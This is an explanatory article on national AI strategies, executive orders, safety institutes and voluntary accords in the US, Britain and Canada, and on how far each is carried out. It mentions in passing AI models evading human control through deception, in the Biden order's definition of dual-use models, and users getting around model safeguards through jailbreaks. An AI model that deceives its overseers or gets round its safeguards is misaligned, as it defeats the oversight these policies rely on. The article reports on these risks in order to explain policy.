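# National AI strategies and voluntary AI safety commitments: how governments organise, fund and negotiate AI safety

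## What governments can do about AI without passing a law

Governments can deal with artificial intelligence (AI) without new legislation in several ways, including national AI strategies and voluntary safety commitments. A national AI strategy, or action plan, is a published government document that sets aims for AI and assigns actions to reach them. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or government that no law requires and that carries no legal penalty if broken. Governments also set up testing institutes, spend money, instruct their own agencies and choose what software to buy. Most government work on the risks of AI has taken one of these forms.

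The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, relies on measures that don't need a new law partly because it has few alternatives. The law firm Lathrop GPM wrote in June 2026 that the country had no comprehensive federal AI law. The approach is also deliberate, and the vice president has praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

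### The executive and the legislature

The executive is the branch of government that runs departments and agencies. It consists of the president or prime minister, the ministers, and the civil service under them. The legislature makes laws and approves spending, and the courts decide what the law allows. In Britain the executive develops policy and drafts bills, according to the UK Parliament's *Government* page, but Parliament has to pass them. Ministers also need Parliament's agreement to introduce a new tax or spend public money, and they bring their spending plans to the House of Commons twice a year, according to the UK Parliament's *Check and approve Government spending and taxation*.

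British ministers sit in Parliament and usually come from its largest party, so a prime minister determined to pass an AI law can often do so. An American president may face a Congress controlled by the other party, which makes it more tempting to act without legislation.

A president who wants to act without Congress usually issues an executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term, as Richards (2021) notes in *Executive Orders*, an introduction for members of Congress. An order has legal force only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. The president can direct the Department of Commerce's work on AI because the department is part of the executive branch, but an order can apply to a private AI company only through a power that a statute already gives.

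Executive orders have two further limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024). An order cannot authorize spending beyond what Congress has appropriated, and the next president can generally repeal it. The report gives the example of a rule, imposed by George H. W. Bush in 1992, that federal contractors must tell employees they need not join a union. Clinton revoked the rule in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Obama revoked it again in 2009.

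### The instruments

An executive that wants to act on AI under existing law has roughly eight instruments, and governments usually combine several of them.

Publishing a strategy is the easiest option. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan has three parts, covering innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, according to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, by the law firm McDermott. A strategy has no effect until officials act on it, and it often takes an executive order to get one written. Trump ordered senior advisers to produce the action plan in a January 2025 executive order, published in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official daily journal.

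A government then needs a lead body, the office or council responsible for coordinating AI policy across departments. Biden's staff set up the White House AI Council under a 2023 order, for example, as ExecutiveGov reported in *GAO Says Some Requirements Under Trustworthy AI EO Have Been Achieved*. Coordination is a problem in the US, where auditors counted ten bodies with a stake in the government's AI efforts, according to FedScoop.

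An AI safety institute is a government body that evaluates AI models but usually cannot compel companies to do anything. It therefore negotiates testing agreements, in which companies let the government examine their models on terms that often stay unpublished. The US AI Safety Institute signed its first such agreements with the developers OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, covering safety research, testing and evaluation, according to Wccftech. It has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

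Legislatures control spending more tightly than any other policy instrument, but the executive has some discretion within the totals they approve. Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the budget office 30 days to find out whether existing grant programmes had funds that could go to applicants building AI tools for detecting software flaws. The order adds no money to what Congress has already approved, and a standard clause makes the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations".

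Governments are also large customers. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319. According to McDermott, it allows federal agencies to buy only large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under a purchasing rule like this, a company can still build other models, but it can't sell them to federal agencies. The effect on the company depends on how much it sells to the government.

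Existing statutory powers can be more forceful because they carry penalties. The June 2026 order directs the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under criminal statutes that include the main federal law against hacking. Congress passed that law in the 1980s without language models in mind, but it still covers these cases, so the president only had to make prosecuting them a priority.

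Finally, governments can negotiate promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI is "super intelligence"), which Trump called "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

### Models, tests and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at the time, but officials need a more exact definition to decide which models a rule covers. American presidents have drawn the line in two ways. Biden's 2023 order set a provisional threshold in computing power, applying its reporting rules to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetical operations. Under the June 2026 order, the National Security Agency uses a classified test of a model's hacking abilities to decide whether it is a "covered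 frontier model". Computing power is easy to measure before a model is tested, but it is only a rough guide to danger. A capability threshold is closer to what worries people, but applying it requires testing the model first.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. When a government body runs one before the model's public release, it is called pre-deployment testing. Some evaluations use a fixed set of questions, on virology for example. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to find the system's faults. The definition of red-teaming in Biden's executive order covers harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and the risks of misuse, so a red team may look for more than security holes.

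A safeguard is any measure that reduces the chance of a model doing harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, or monitoring accounts for misuse. Capabilities and safeguards need separate tests because a model that refuses to help with a weapon may still be capable of explaining how to make one, and users do find ways around refusals. Biden's order therefore counted a model with dangerous abilities as dangerous even if its developer had added safeguards.

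Developers usually publish some of their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and describes how they tested it. System cards are the main public record of what happens inside the companies, but the companies write them and choose what to leave out where no law prescribes the contents.

### The Biden order and its revocation

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, is the most ambitious attempt so far to govern AI through the American executive alone. It fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, and counts of its requirements differ. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive on behalf of Congress, counts over 100 requirements for agencies, while Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* lists 150.

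Most of them were instructions to agencies, with deadlines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which later housed the US AI Safety Institute, had 270 days to produce guidelines for red-teaming. The Department of Energy also had 270 days to plan tools for testing whether a model's outputs could help someone create nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The Treasury had 150 days to publish a report on how banks should manage AI-related cybersecurity risks.

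One section of Biden's executive order on AI placed duties on companies by relying on an existing statute, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president certain powers over industry for national defence. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests.

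Until the Secretary of Commerce chose other limits, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters had to report too, if the cluster could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. The two general thresholds fit together. A cluster exactly at the limit, running at its theoretical maximum, would need 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds to train a model at the limit, which is about eleven and a half days. (Real clusters run well below their maximum, so the true figure would be longer.)

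This section let the government see what companies were building but gave officials no power to stop them from training or releasing a model.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, through item (ggg) in section 2 of Order 14148, according to the statutory notes on the legal site Counsel Stack. This also ended the instruction on which the companies' reporting was based. Repeal does not by itself erase guidance that agencies have already written, however, and three days later Trump signed the order that commissioned the action plan. In it, he also told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. The budget office then issued two new memoranda on how agencies should use and buy AI, according to the GAO. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*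 (2026) calls the Biden policies "overreaching and harmful".

### Main events, 2017 to 2026

- 2017: Canada published one of the first national AI strategies in March, and China published its own in July.
- July 2023: Seven American AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110.
- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.
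- 13 January 2025: The British government published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan*.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revoked Biden's order.
- July 2025: The White House published *America's AI Action Plan*.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to frontier models.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies signed the Accord at the White House.

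### What it means for an instrument to work

It is more useful to judge these instruments by whether they were carried out, whether they changed what companies or agencies did, and whether those changes would have happened anyway. Governments tend to judge them by whether they exist, such as whether a strategy has been published, an institute has opened or companies have signed.

It is hard to establish whether agencies carried out Biden's AI order, and the answer depends on who is checking. Three months after he signed it, agencies reported that they had completed every action due by then, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Stanford HAI looked at the 21 requirements due within those 90 days and could verify 11 as fully implemented, with another eight in progress. Both accounts may be accurate, because the Stanford researchers worked from public information and an agency may finish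 a task without publishing anything about it. The GAO's 2024 review, *Artificial Intelligence*, found that agencies had fully carried out all 13 of the requirements it examined. But those requirements concerned management and hiring inside the government, and the auditors had picked ones with clear expectations, so the result is weak evidence about the harder parts of the order.

An agency can also complete every task it was assigned without changing much. If it is told to set up a council, it has followed the instruction once the council exists, whatever the council then does. The second part of the test is therefore whether anyone acts differently, such as a developer delaying a release because of what government testers found, or an agency dropping a system it would otherwise have kept. Sometimes even a clear presidential instruction does not bring about the intended change. Obama ordered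 the closure of the Guantánamo Bay detention facility in his first week in office, and it was still open when the Congressional Research Service wrote about it in 2024.

Official progress reports usually leave out what companies would have done anyway. Companies have their own reasons to test their models, such as avoiding lawsuits, keeping customers and preventing a public disaster. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, months before the White House commitments and Biden's executive order, so neither started the practice. They might still have made it more thorough or spread it to companies that would not otherwise have adopted it. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without them, but they can check whether a company changed its behaviour before or after it promised to, and whether companies that promised nothing made the same change. If a company continued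 a practice after Biden's order was revoked in January 2025, the order was no longer sustaining that practice, although it may have prompted the company to start.

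## National AI strategies compared, and whether they are carried out

Dozens of countries have published national AI strategies since Canada and China did so in 2017. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) compares strategies from countries as different as Argentina, Benin, China and Iceland, along with regional strategies from the African Union and the European Union. These strategies vary a good deal in what officials are supposed to do about the risks of AI, and in how much of it they do.

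### The parts of a strategy

A strategy that officials can carry out and outsiders can check has five parts. The aim is the result the government wants, such as keeping AI models from helping people build weapons. An action is a task that should bring that result closer. Each action needs an owner (a named agency or official who answers for it), a deadline, and money. Real strategies often leave some of these out. Without an owner and a deadline, nobody in particular is responsible for finishing an action by a set date.

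A document with aims but no actions is a vision statement, not a strategy. A law creates duties or powers that courts can enforce, which a strategy can't do. *America's AI Action Plan* contains over a hundred actions but introduces no new laws or regulatory mandates, as the lawyer Joseph Lazzarotti noted when the White House published it. A budget authorizes spending but might not specify what the money should achieve.

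Governments mix these types freely. The AI plan that the British Treasury announced in October 2026 is closer to a budget than to a strategy, and the White House's national policy framework of March 2026 is mostly a list of requests to Congress.

### Two safety actions from the American plan

The American plan's main measure on dangerous capabilities has three of the five parts: an aim, an action and an owner. The government aims to be at the forefront of evaluating the national security risks of frontier models, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. CAISI is to test these models in partnership with the companies that develop them, with help from agencies that know about weapons and hacking. The plan's text, reproduced in the online policy archive AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gives no deadline or funding for this work. White House officials expected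 agencies to implement the plan's policies within six to twelve months, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), but this was a general expectation, not a deadline for any one task.

The plan gives one biosecurity measure an aim and an action but doesn't assign it to any agency. Laboratories can order DNA from commercial suppliers, and a malicious customer could order pieces of a dangerous virus. The plan would require every institution that receives federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It would also replace voluntary attestation with real enforcement. A companion action is assigned to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which is supposed to bring government and industry together to set up a way for DNA suppliers to share data about suspicious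 customers.

Thirteen months later, the results differed. CAISI had published evaluations of the models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, jointly with Britain's AISI, a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of a model called Kimi K3, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by a Washington think tank. All three models are Chinese. This work therefore fits a neighbouring action in the plan, on the AI systems of America's adversaries, better than it fits the one on frontier models in general. (CAISI also has agreements to test American models.)

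The Wilson Center found neither a new government-wide requirement on DNA nor the data-sharing mechanism. A 2024 screening framework still applies to federal life-sciences funding, but it relies on suppliers attesting that they follow the rules, the weakness the plan was meant to fix. Some of the work may not be public. The lack of an assigned owner can't fully explain the missing results, because the data-sharing mechanism had an owner and didn't appear either. It probably helped that CAISI already existed and tests models as its main job, whereas the DNA actions required someone to write a new rule or persuade an industry to cooperate.

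### The place of safety in American, British and Canadian strategies

The American plan, whose full title begins "Winning the Race", contains more technical safety work than its title and its first group of actions, on removing regulation, suggest. The White House acknowledges in the plan that even experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It tells DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to launch a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control of AI systems, and robustness against attack. Other actions would set up a centre for sharing information about AI security threats and update the government's instructions for handling cyber incidents to cover AI.

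The plan justifies the interpretability research mainly by its usefulness to the military and other agencies, which can't rely on unpredictable systems where lives are at stake. It treats risk largely as a matter of national security. It also directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks.

The White House's March 2026 framework, in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), makes requests to Congress in seven parts. In the first, on children, the White House asks Congress to require, for example, age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use and features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Only one passage covers frontier models. It is in the part about local communities, which also covers scams against the elderly and grants to small businesses.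 There, the White House asks Congress to make sure that national security agencies can understand what frontier models are capable of and can plan for any dangers, in consultation with the developers.

The White House framework also asks Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and not to create a new federal body to make rules for AI. If Congress did everything the framework asks, federal officials might understand frontier models better, but they would gain no new power over the companies that build them.

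The British *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 was a plan for growth from the start. Matt Clifford, a government adviser on AI, wrote it, and the government agreed to carry out all 50 of his recommendations, according to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*. The first of its four guiding principles is that Britain should be "on the side of innovators". The others concern government as a customer for AI, attracting capital and talent, and building on existing strengths, and none of the four is about safety.

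Britain's technology department, DSIT, calls safe and trusted AI "a precondition for growth and public service transformation" in its one-year progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). The main safety commitment is £240 million for AISI to expand its testing and research. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, made a similar argument in a January 2026 speech, in which she described AISI's expertise as an advantage for Britain and promised not to burden business with red tape.

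By October 2026 the British government was putting security first, at least in how it presented its spending. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published shortly before the Budget, opens its list of investments with a section on AI security. The largest item is £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. AISI gets £120 million, and two cyber-defence projects get £130 million between them. These four items total £415 million. The Treasury still justifies the spending partly by growth, arguing that Britain will only get the economic benefits of AI if its infrastructure and businesses can withstand attacks.

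Canada published its strategy, *AI for All*, in June 2026, and protecting Canadians is the first of its six pillars. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) calls trust "the north star". It argues that people won't use AI unless they trust it, and that they need protection from its harms before they will trust it. The government reports that Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries in a survey of trust in AI systems and that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. Only 12 percent of Canadian businesses were using AI to produce goods or services.

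The promises on protection are much vaguer than those on adoption. The Canadian government's eleven outcomes include that business adoption should reach 60 percent by 2034, that the use of AI should help create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031, and that Canada should have a world-leading supercomputer by 2031. On safety, the government promises that the strategy will protect Canadians, particularly children, against AI risks and online harms, but it gives no number or date.

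On the day Canada published its AI strategy, *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (Baxter, 2026) described it as light on timelines and details, and *Canada unveils $2.3bn AI strategy with papal nudge on safety* (Stan, 2026) reported that it had no concrete timetable for safety regulation. The strategy includes some money for safety research. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reported that Canada's three national AI institutes and its AI safety institute will together receive over $200 million.

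| Document | Main aim | Where risk comes in | Main commitment on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Win the AI race | National security and technical research | CAISI to evaluate frontier models, with no deadline or budget |
| White House framework, March 2026 | One light set of national rules | Mainly child safety, with one passage on frontier models | Congress to ensure that security agencies understand frontier models |
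| UK AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | Growth and better public services | A precondition for growth | £240 million for AISI |
| Canada's AI for All, June 2026 | Adoption and sovereignty, built on trust | First of six pillars | Updated privacy and online safety laws and stronger safety capabilities, without a timetable |
| UK Treasury plan, October 2026 | Security, British industry and jobs | First group of investments | £165 million for biosecurity and £120 million more for AISI |

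The British and Canadian governments value safety largely because it makes people willing to use AI. This gives them a reason to address harms the public notices, such as scams or privacy breaches, but a weaker reason to address dangers users never see, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. It gives them no reason to support measures that would slow adoption. The American concern with national security is a stronger reason to address those hidden dangers, but it gives little reason to help people whom an AI system has treated unfairly.

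At least two of the three governments, Britain and Canada, are willing to set targets in areas other than safety. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, its official response to Clifford's recommendations, commits to increasing publicly controlled computing power at least twentyfold by 2030. Safety is harder to measure than computing power. AISI has tested 30 frontier models, according to DSIT, but the number of tests doesn't measure how safe the models are. A government could still set dates for steps such as introducing a bill or testing every new frontier model before its release.

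### Delivery in the United States

To find out whether a government has carried out a strategy, researchers usually divide it into separate tasks and look for public evidence that each has been done. They don't always agree on the number of tasks. The Wilson Center counts 103 recommendations in the American plan, while *Total Policy Actions*, a website that sorts them by agency, lists roughly 125 to 150, depending on how one counts tasks that several agencies share. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, tracks who is responsible for each of the main provisions.

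In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, which predates the plan, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) made one of the most careful counts. The United States had no single national AI strategy at the time, so they used three documents that together served much of the same purpose: two executive orders from Trump's first term, one on American leadership in AI and one on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They split these into 45 requirements and searched public sources in October and November 2022 for signs that agencies had met them.

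Researchers could verify that agencies had carried out fewer than 40 percent of the requirements. The leadership order required agencies to publish plans for their approach to regulating AI, but about 88 percent of the agencies it probably covered had not done so. Roughly half or more of agencies had failed to publish an inventory of their own uses of AI, including some that were demonstrably using machine learning.

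As with the Biden order, agencies may have completed some work without leaving a public record. But they were required to publish the plans and inventories, so this can't explain the missing ones. Lawrence and colleagues blame vague instructions and a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership. They recommend that future orders specify which agencies must comply and which kinds of AI count. Because all three documents had the force of law, the result is more worrying for strategies that aren't legally binding.

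Agencies did better under Biden. According to Stanford HAI, 86 percent of large agencies had published plans for complying with the budget office's new AI rules by October 2024, compared with 12 percent of covered agencies under the earlier leadership order. The difference is big, but the true improvement may be smaller, because the two groups of agencies are not identical and large agencies have more staff to write plans. In its earlier review of the Biden order's first 90 days, Stanford HAI said the order defined tasks much more clearly than its predecessors, assigned responsibility for them and set timelines. It also thought that public scrutiny had pushed the White House and the agencies to provide leadership and resources.

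After the order's first year, the White House again reported that every action due had been completed on schedule, more than a hundred in total, according to MeriTalk (2024).

The Wilson Center audited progress on Trump's action plan as of 27 August 2026. It found that the administration had completed seven of the 103 recommendations, had partly implemented 54 and was still working on nine. The auditors could not verify the remaining 33 from public information. They conclude that a majority of the recommendations have made progress, but that majority depends on the 54 partly implemented ones. "Completed" is a modest standard, since it means that the administration has produced a public administrative output, such as guidance.

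Most of the evidence the Wilson Center's audit found consists of documents and procedures. The Department of Energy has chosen four sites for data centres on federal land, but the audit found no completed data centre and no electricity delivered as a result of the plan. The Department of Commerce received 78 applications to its programme for exporting American AI but had not publicly named any winners. Agencies have new ways to buy AI products, but the GAO found that four agencies, including the one that runs much of federal purchasing, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

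The safety work has the same weakness. CAISI's evaluations are public, but the Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use the results when they buy software or protect critical infrastructure. Evaluations add useful public knowledge even if no one acts on them, but they make infrastructure safer only if they change someone's decisions.

Carrying out a strategy in full would not necessarily make AI safer. Some of the Trump administration's clearest progress has been in removing rules. In September 2025 it asked businesses which federal regulations were holding AI back, and in December Trump signed an order creating a process to identify state AI laws that the administration might challenge. In January 2026 the Department of Justice set up a task force solely to challenge such laws.

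### Delivery in Britain and Canada

In January 2026 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced that it had met 38 of the 50 actions in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* after one year. The figures appear on a public dashboard built by the prime minister's data science team, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*. Governments rarely make their progress this easy to follow, but the British government itself decides whether each action has been met.

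The meaning of "met" varies a good deal. One of DSIT's results is that AI now assists with a third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service, about 2.4 million scans, which is a change in what hospitals do. Another is that the government has designated five AI Growth Zones, where it makes data centres easier to build, but the same report lists "bringing AI Growth Zones from designation to delivery" among the work still ahead. techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, welcomed the update in a statement titled *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026).

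Progress was slower on regulation than on the plan as a whole. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) calculated that the government had met only half of the regulatory recommendations. For instance, it was still working with regulators on sandboxes, which let companies try out products under supervision when existing rules would get in the way. These recommendations mostly aimed to make it easier to bring AI products to market, so the shortfall doesn't mean that Britain missed half of its safety targets.

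Parliament has had more success getting dates from the government. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines how departments spend money, made recommendations in a report on the use of AI in government. On 19 May 2026 Emran Mian, the most senior civil servant at DSIT, wrote to the committee about them. According to Beyond the Vote's summary of the letter, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), Mian moved the delivery dates for five recommendations and reported that DSIT had completed one, on digital skills.

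DSIT had promised an improved system for buying AI by January 2026 and now expects it in September. The deadlines for two recommendations on outdated computer systems, covering their cost and how departments track the money for fixing them, slipped from January to the autumn. The deadlines for two more, on putting digital specialists into senior posts, moved to December. The letter attributes the delays to limited resources and a reorganisation, and Mian remains committed to delivering the recommendations in full.

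These delays look worse than anything in the audit of the American plan mostly because DSIT had given dates, so the committee could see that the work was eight months or more behind and ask why. For the American plan, the Wilson Center could only report that there was no public evidence of action on a third of the recommendations. It suggests that Congress require regular progress reports on all 103.

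It is too early to judge whether Canada has carried out its strategy. The government published it in June 2026, and many of the target dates are five to eight years away, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Voters will be able to replace the government before most of those dates. Any later audit will also have to separate new work from old, because the strategy's spending of more than C$2 billion covers both new programmes and ones the government had already announced, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*.

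### Whether a strategy causes results

Much of the work in these strategies was already under way when governments published them. The US Department of Energy identified 16 possible federal sites for data centres in April 2025, three months before the action plan. AISI was testing models before Britain had an *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, and DSIT's figure of 30 models tested doesn't separate tests done before the plan from those done after. The extra money may well have let AISI test more models or test them more thoroughly, but the total doesn't show how much it helped.

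A strategy's aim can sometimes advance without government action. The American plan proposed a better financial market for computing power, so that start-ups and academics could buy it without signing long contracts. The Wilson Center found no sign that the federal government had created such a market. In August 2026, the chip company Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements to finance AI computing. An official could present these agreements as progress on the plan, though the companies had plenty of commercial reasons to make them.

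It is also hard to separate the effect of a strategy from the effect of the legal instruments around it. Trump signed three executive orders alongside the action plan, on data centres, AI exports and the political neutrality of AI models that agencies buy. The data centre and export orders set up the procedures behind much of the progress that the Wilson Center found in those areas. A presidential order gives an agency a clearer instruction than a mention in a plan does. The plan's safety actions on testing frontier models and screening DNA orders started without that advantage, because none of the three executive orders covered them.

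Events can influence what a government does more than its strategy. In June 2026 the US administration temporarily restricted foreign access to an Anthropic model because the company's partners had reported ways to get around the model's safeguards. This was much more forceful than anything the action plan recommends for American frontier models.

The best evidence that the wording of instructions matters comes from federal agencies that ignored Trump's first-term orders and then largely complied with Biden's. Both presidents instructed many of the same agencies only a few years apart, so most features of American government were the same. But interest in AI rose enormously in between, especially after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and this alone would have made agencies take the subject more seriously. The comparison also concerns whether agencies published plans, which is one of the easiest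 things to ask of them.

*Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on national control over AI, describes Bareis and Katzenbach's argument that strategies work less directly, because the story a government tells about AI helps to bring that version of AI about. This is plausible, since investors and researchers pay attention to where a government wants to go, and a strategy about winning a race may encourage people to behave as if they were in one. But the review concludes that strategy texts are better evidence of what governments intend than of what they carry out or how society changes as a result.

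Most academic comparisons of strategies look only at the text and don't check whether governments carried it out. *Strategic AI Governance* (2024) describes one that counted how many of 34 strategies published between 2016 and 2020 covered each theme. A count like this can show that governments have become more interested in safety or jobs, for example. But a country that writes one paragraph about safety and does nothing would score the same as one that writes the paragraph and sets up a testing institute.

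### Readiness indices

Several organisations rank countries on how well prepared they are for AI, and governments quote the rankings that suit their argument. The consultancy Oxford Insights, for example, assesses how ready governments are to use AI. Lawrence and colleagues mention that one of its indicators is digital and data skills within government.

Those skills are somewhat relevant to safety. Lawrence and colleagues found that a lack of expertise was one reason American agencies didn't carry out their instructions, and a government without technical staff can't test a frontier model. But the same engineers could work on something unrelated to safety, such as processing tax returns faster. A high score for skills therefore shows that a government could do safety work, but not whether it does any.

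Rankings of AI adoption are even less useful for measuring safety. Canada's strategy puts the country 15th in the world for individual use of AI and treats this as a gap to close. A higher rank would mean that more Canadians were using AI, including any systems with poor safeguards. A measure of safety would have to include factors such as how many frontier models a government has tested before release and whether developers fixed the problems it found.

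## Who is in charge of AI inside a government

Strategies assign work to many agencies, so most governments also name a lead body to coordinate them. How much that body achieves depends largely on whether it can bring departments together and collect information from them, settle disputes between them, spend its own budget, or give orders that other agencies must follow.

Few coordinating bodies can give orders, so a body put in charge of AI policy usually has to rely on persuasion or on the leader who created it. The Committee on National Security Systems, which Trump re-established in June 2026, is an exception. It can issue binding security directives to every agency that owns or operates a national security computer system, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Defends America’s Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026).

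| Type of body | What it is | What it can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Task force | A temporary group with a set job | Convene and recommend |
| Cabinet committee | A group of ministers | Convene and decide, since its members run the departments |
| Ministry | A permanent department under a minister | Spend, and instruct its own agencies but not other ministries |
| Adviser, or "czar" | A person whom the leader trusts to follow the subject | Convene informally, for as long as the leader listens |

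One person can fit several of these descriptions. Jay Clayton, whom the American press calls the AI czar, also chairs a task force and oversees the country's intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence.

### The US Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced that task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on social media on 4 October 2026, five days after the six companies signed the Accord. Clayton's three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Vice President JD Vance, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also serve, as Riley reported in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (2026). The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

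The Force's main job is to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI, which will also determine what the federal government is responsible for, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The report will cover how the government handles the disclosure of security breaches, followed by recommendations on how agencies can respond better with their existing powers. Under its charter, the Force must also plan for threats that AI makes possible while preventing "overregulation and regulatory capture". Trump said the group would consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

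Gold reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) that the Force's 120 days began when it adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. They should therefore end on 12 February 2027. At that meeting, the members also agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

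The leaders have divided up some of the work. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the Accord. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael is building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). The leaders also told companies that late notification and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated".

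It is unclear what the Force could do to a company that ignored this warning. The administration gave few details of its powers when it announced the group, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to Win AI Race* (2026), and the first meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules. The Force can bring companies together, and in December it got the six companies to agree on dates for hiring outside auditors, among other steps, but these pledges remain voluntary, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

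The members have more power through their own offices. Ferguson's agency can take companies to court for deceiving consumers, for example, and Hegseth runs a department that buys a great deal of software. The Force could therefore have a large effect if its members agreed, but they don't agree on much. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bessent and Wiles have quietly encouraged some oversight of AI companies, while Michael is wary of new regulation and of anything that might slow development. Kupor told Curi that the Force might end up recommending that different agencies each regulate part of AI, which would divide the government's AI work again after four months together.

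### Britain after its technology ministry

Until July 2026 Britain was the standard example of a country with a technology ministry. The ministry, DSIT, had a budget and a secretary of state in the Cabinet, and AISI was part of it. Parliament knew whom to question about AI. But DSIT could not give orders to the health or defence ministries, so it depended on other departments to carry out much of the government's AI plan.

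Andy Burnham scrapped DSIT, the department responsible for AI, on becoming prime minister that month. In the same reshuffle, Kanishka Narayan became the first British AI minister to attend Cabinet, as Stanciuc reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026). Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, wrote that the changes scattered technology policy across government and found that experts were divided about them. Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, reported that members of the Lords used an urgent question to press the government on what would happen to funding and strategy for AI and science.

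They had good reason to ask, because Burnham had just abolished DSIT, and the delayed reforms it had promised MPs were still due by the end of the year.

On 24 July the British government announced an AI Taskforce for the prime minister, with the former science minister Patrick Vallance as chair. This would put AI "at the very centre of government", according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). The taskforce borrows methods from the one used during the Covid-19 pandemic, as Saran noted in *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair* (2026).

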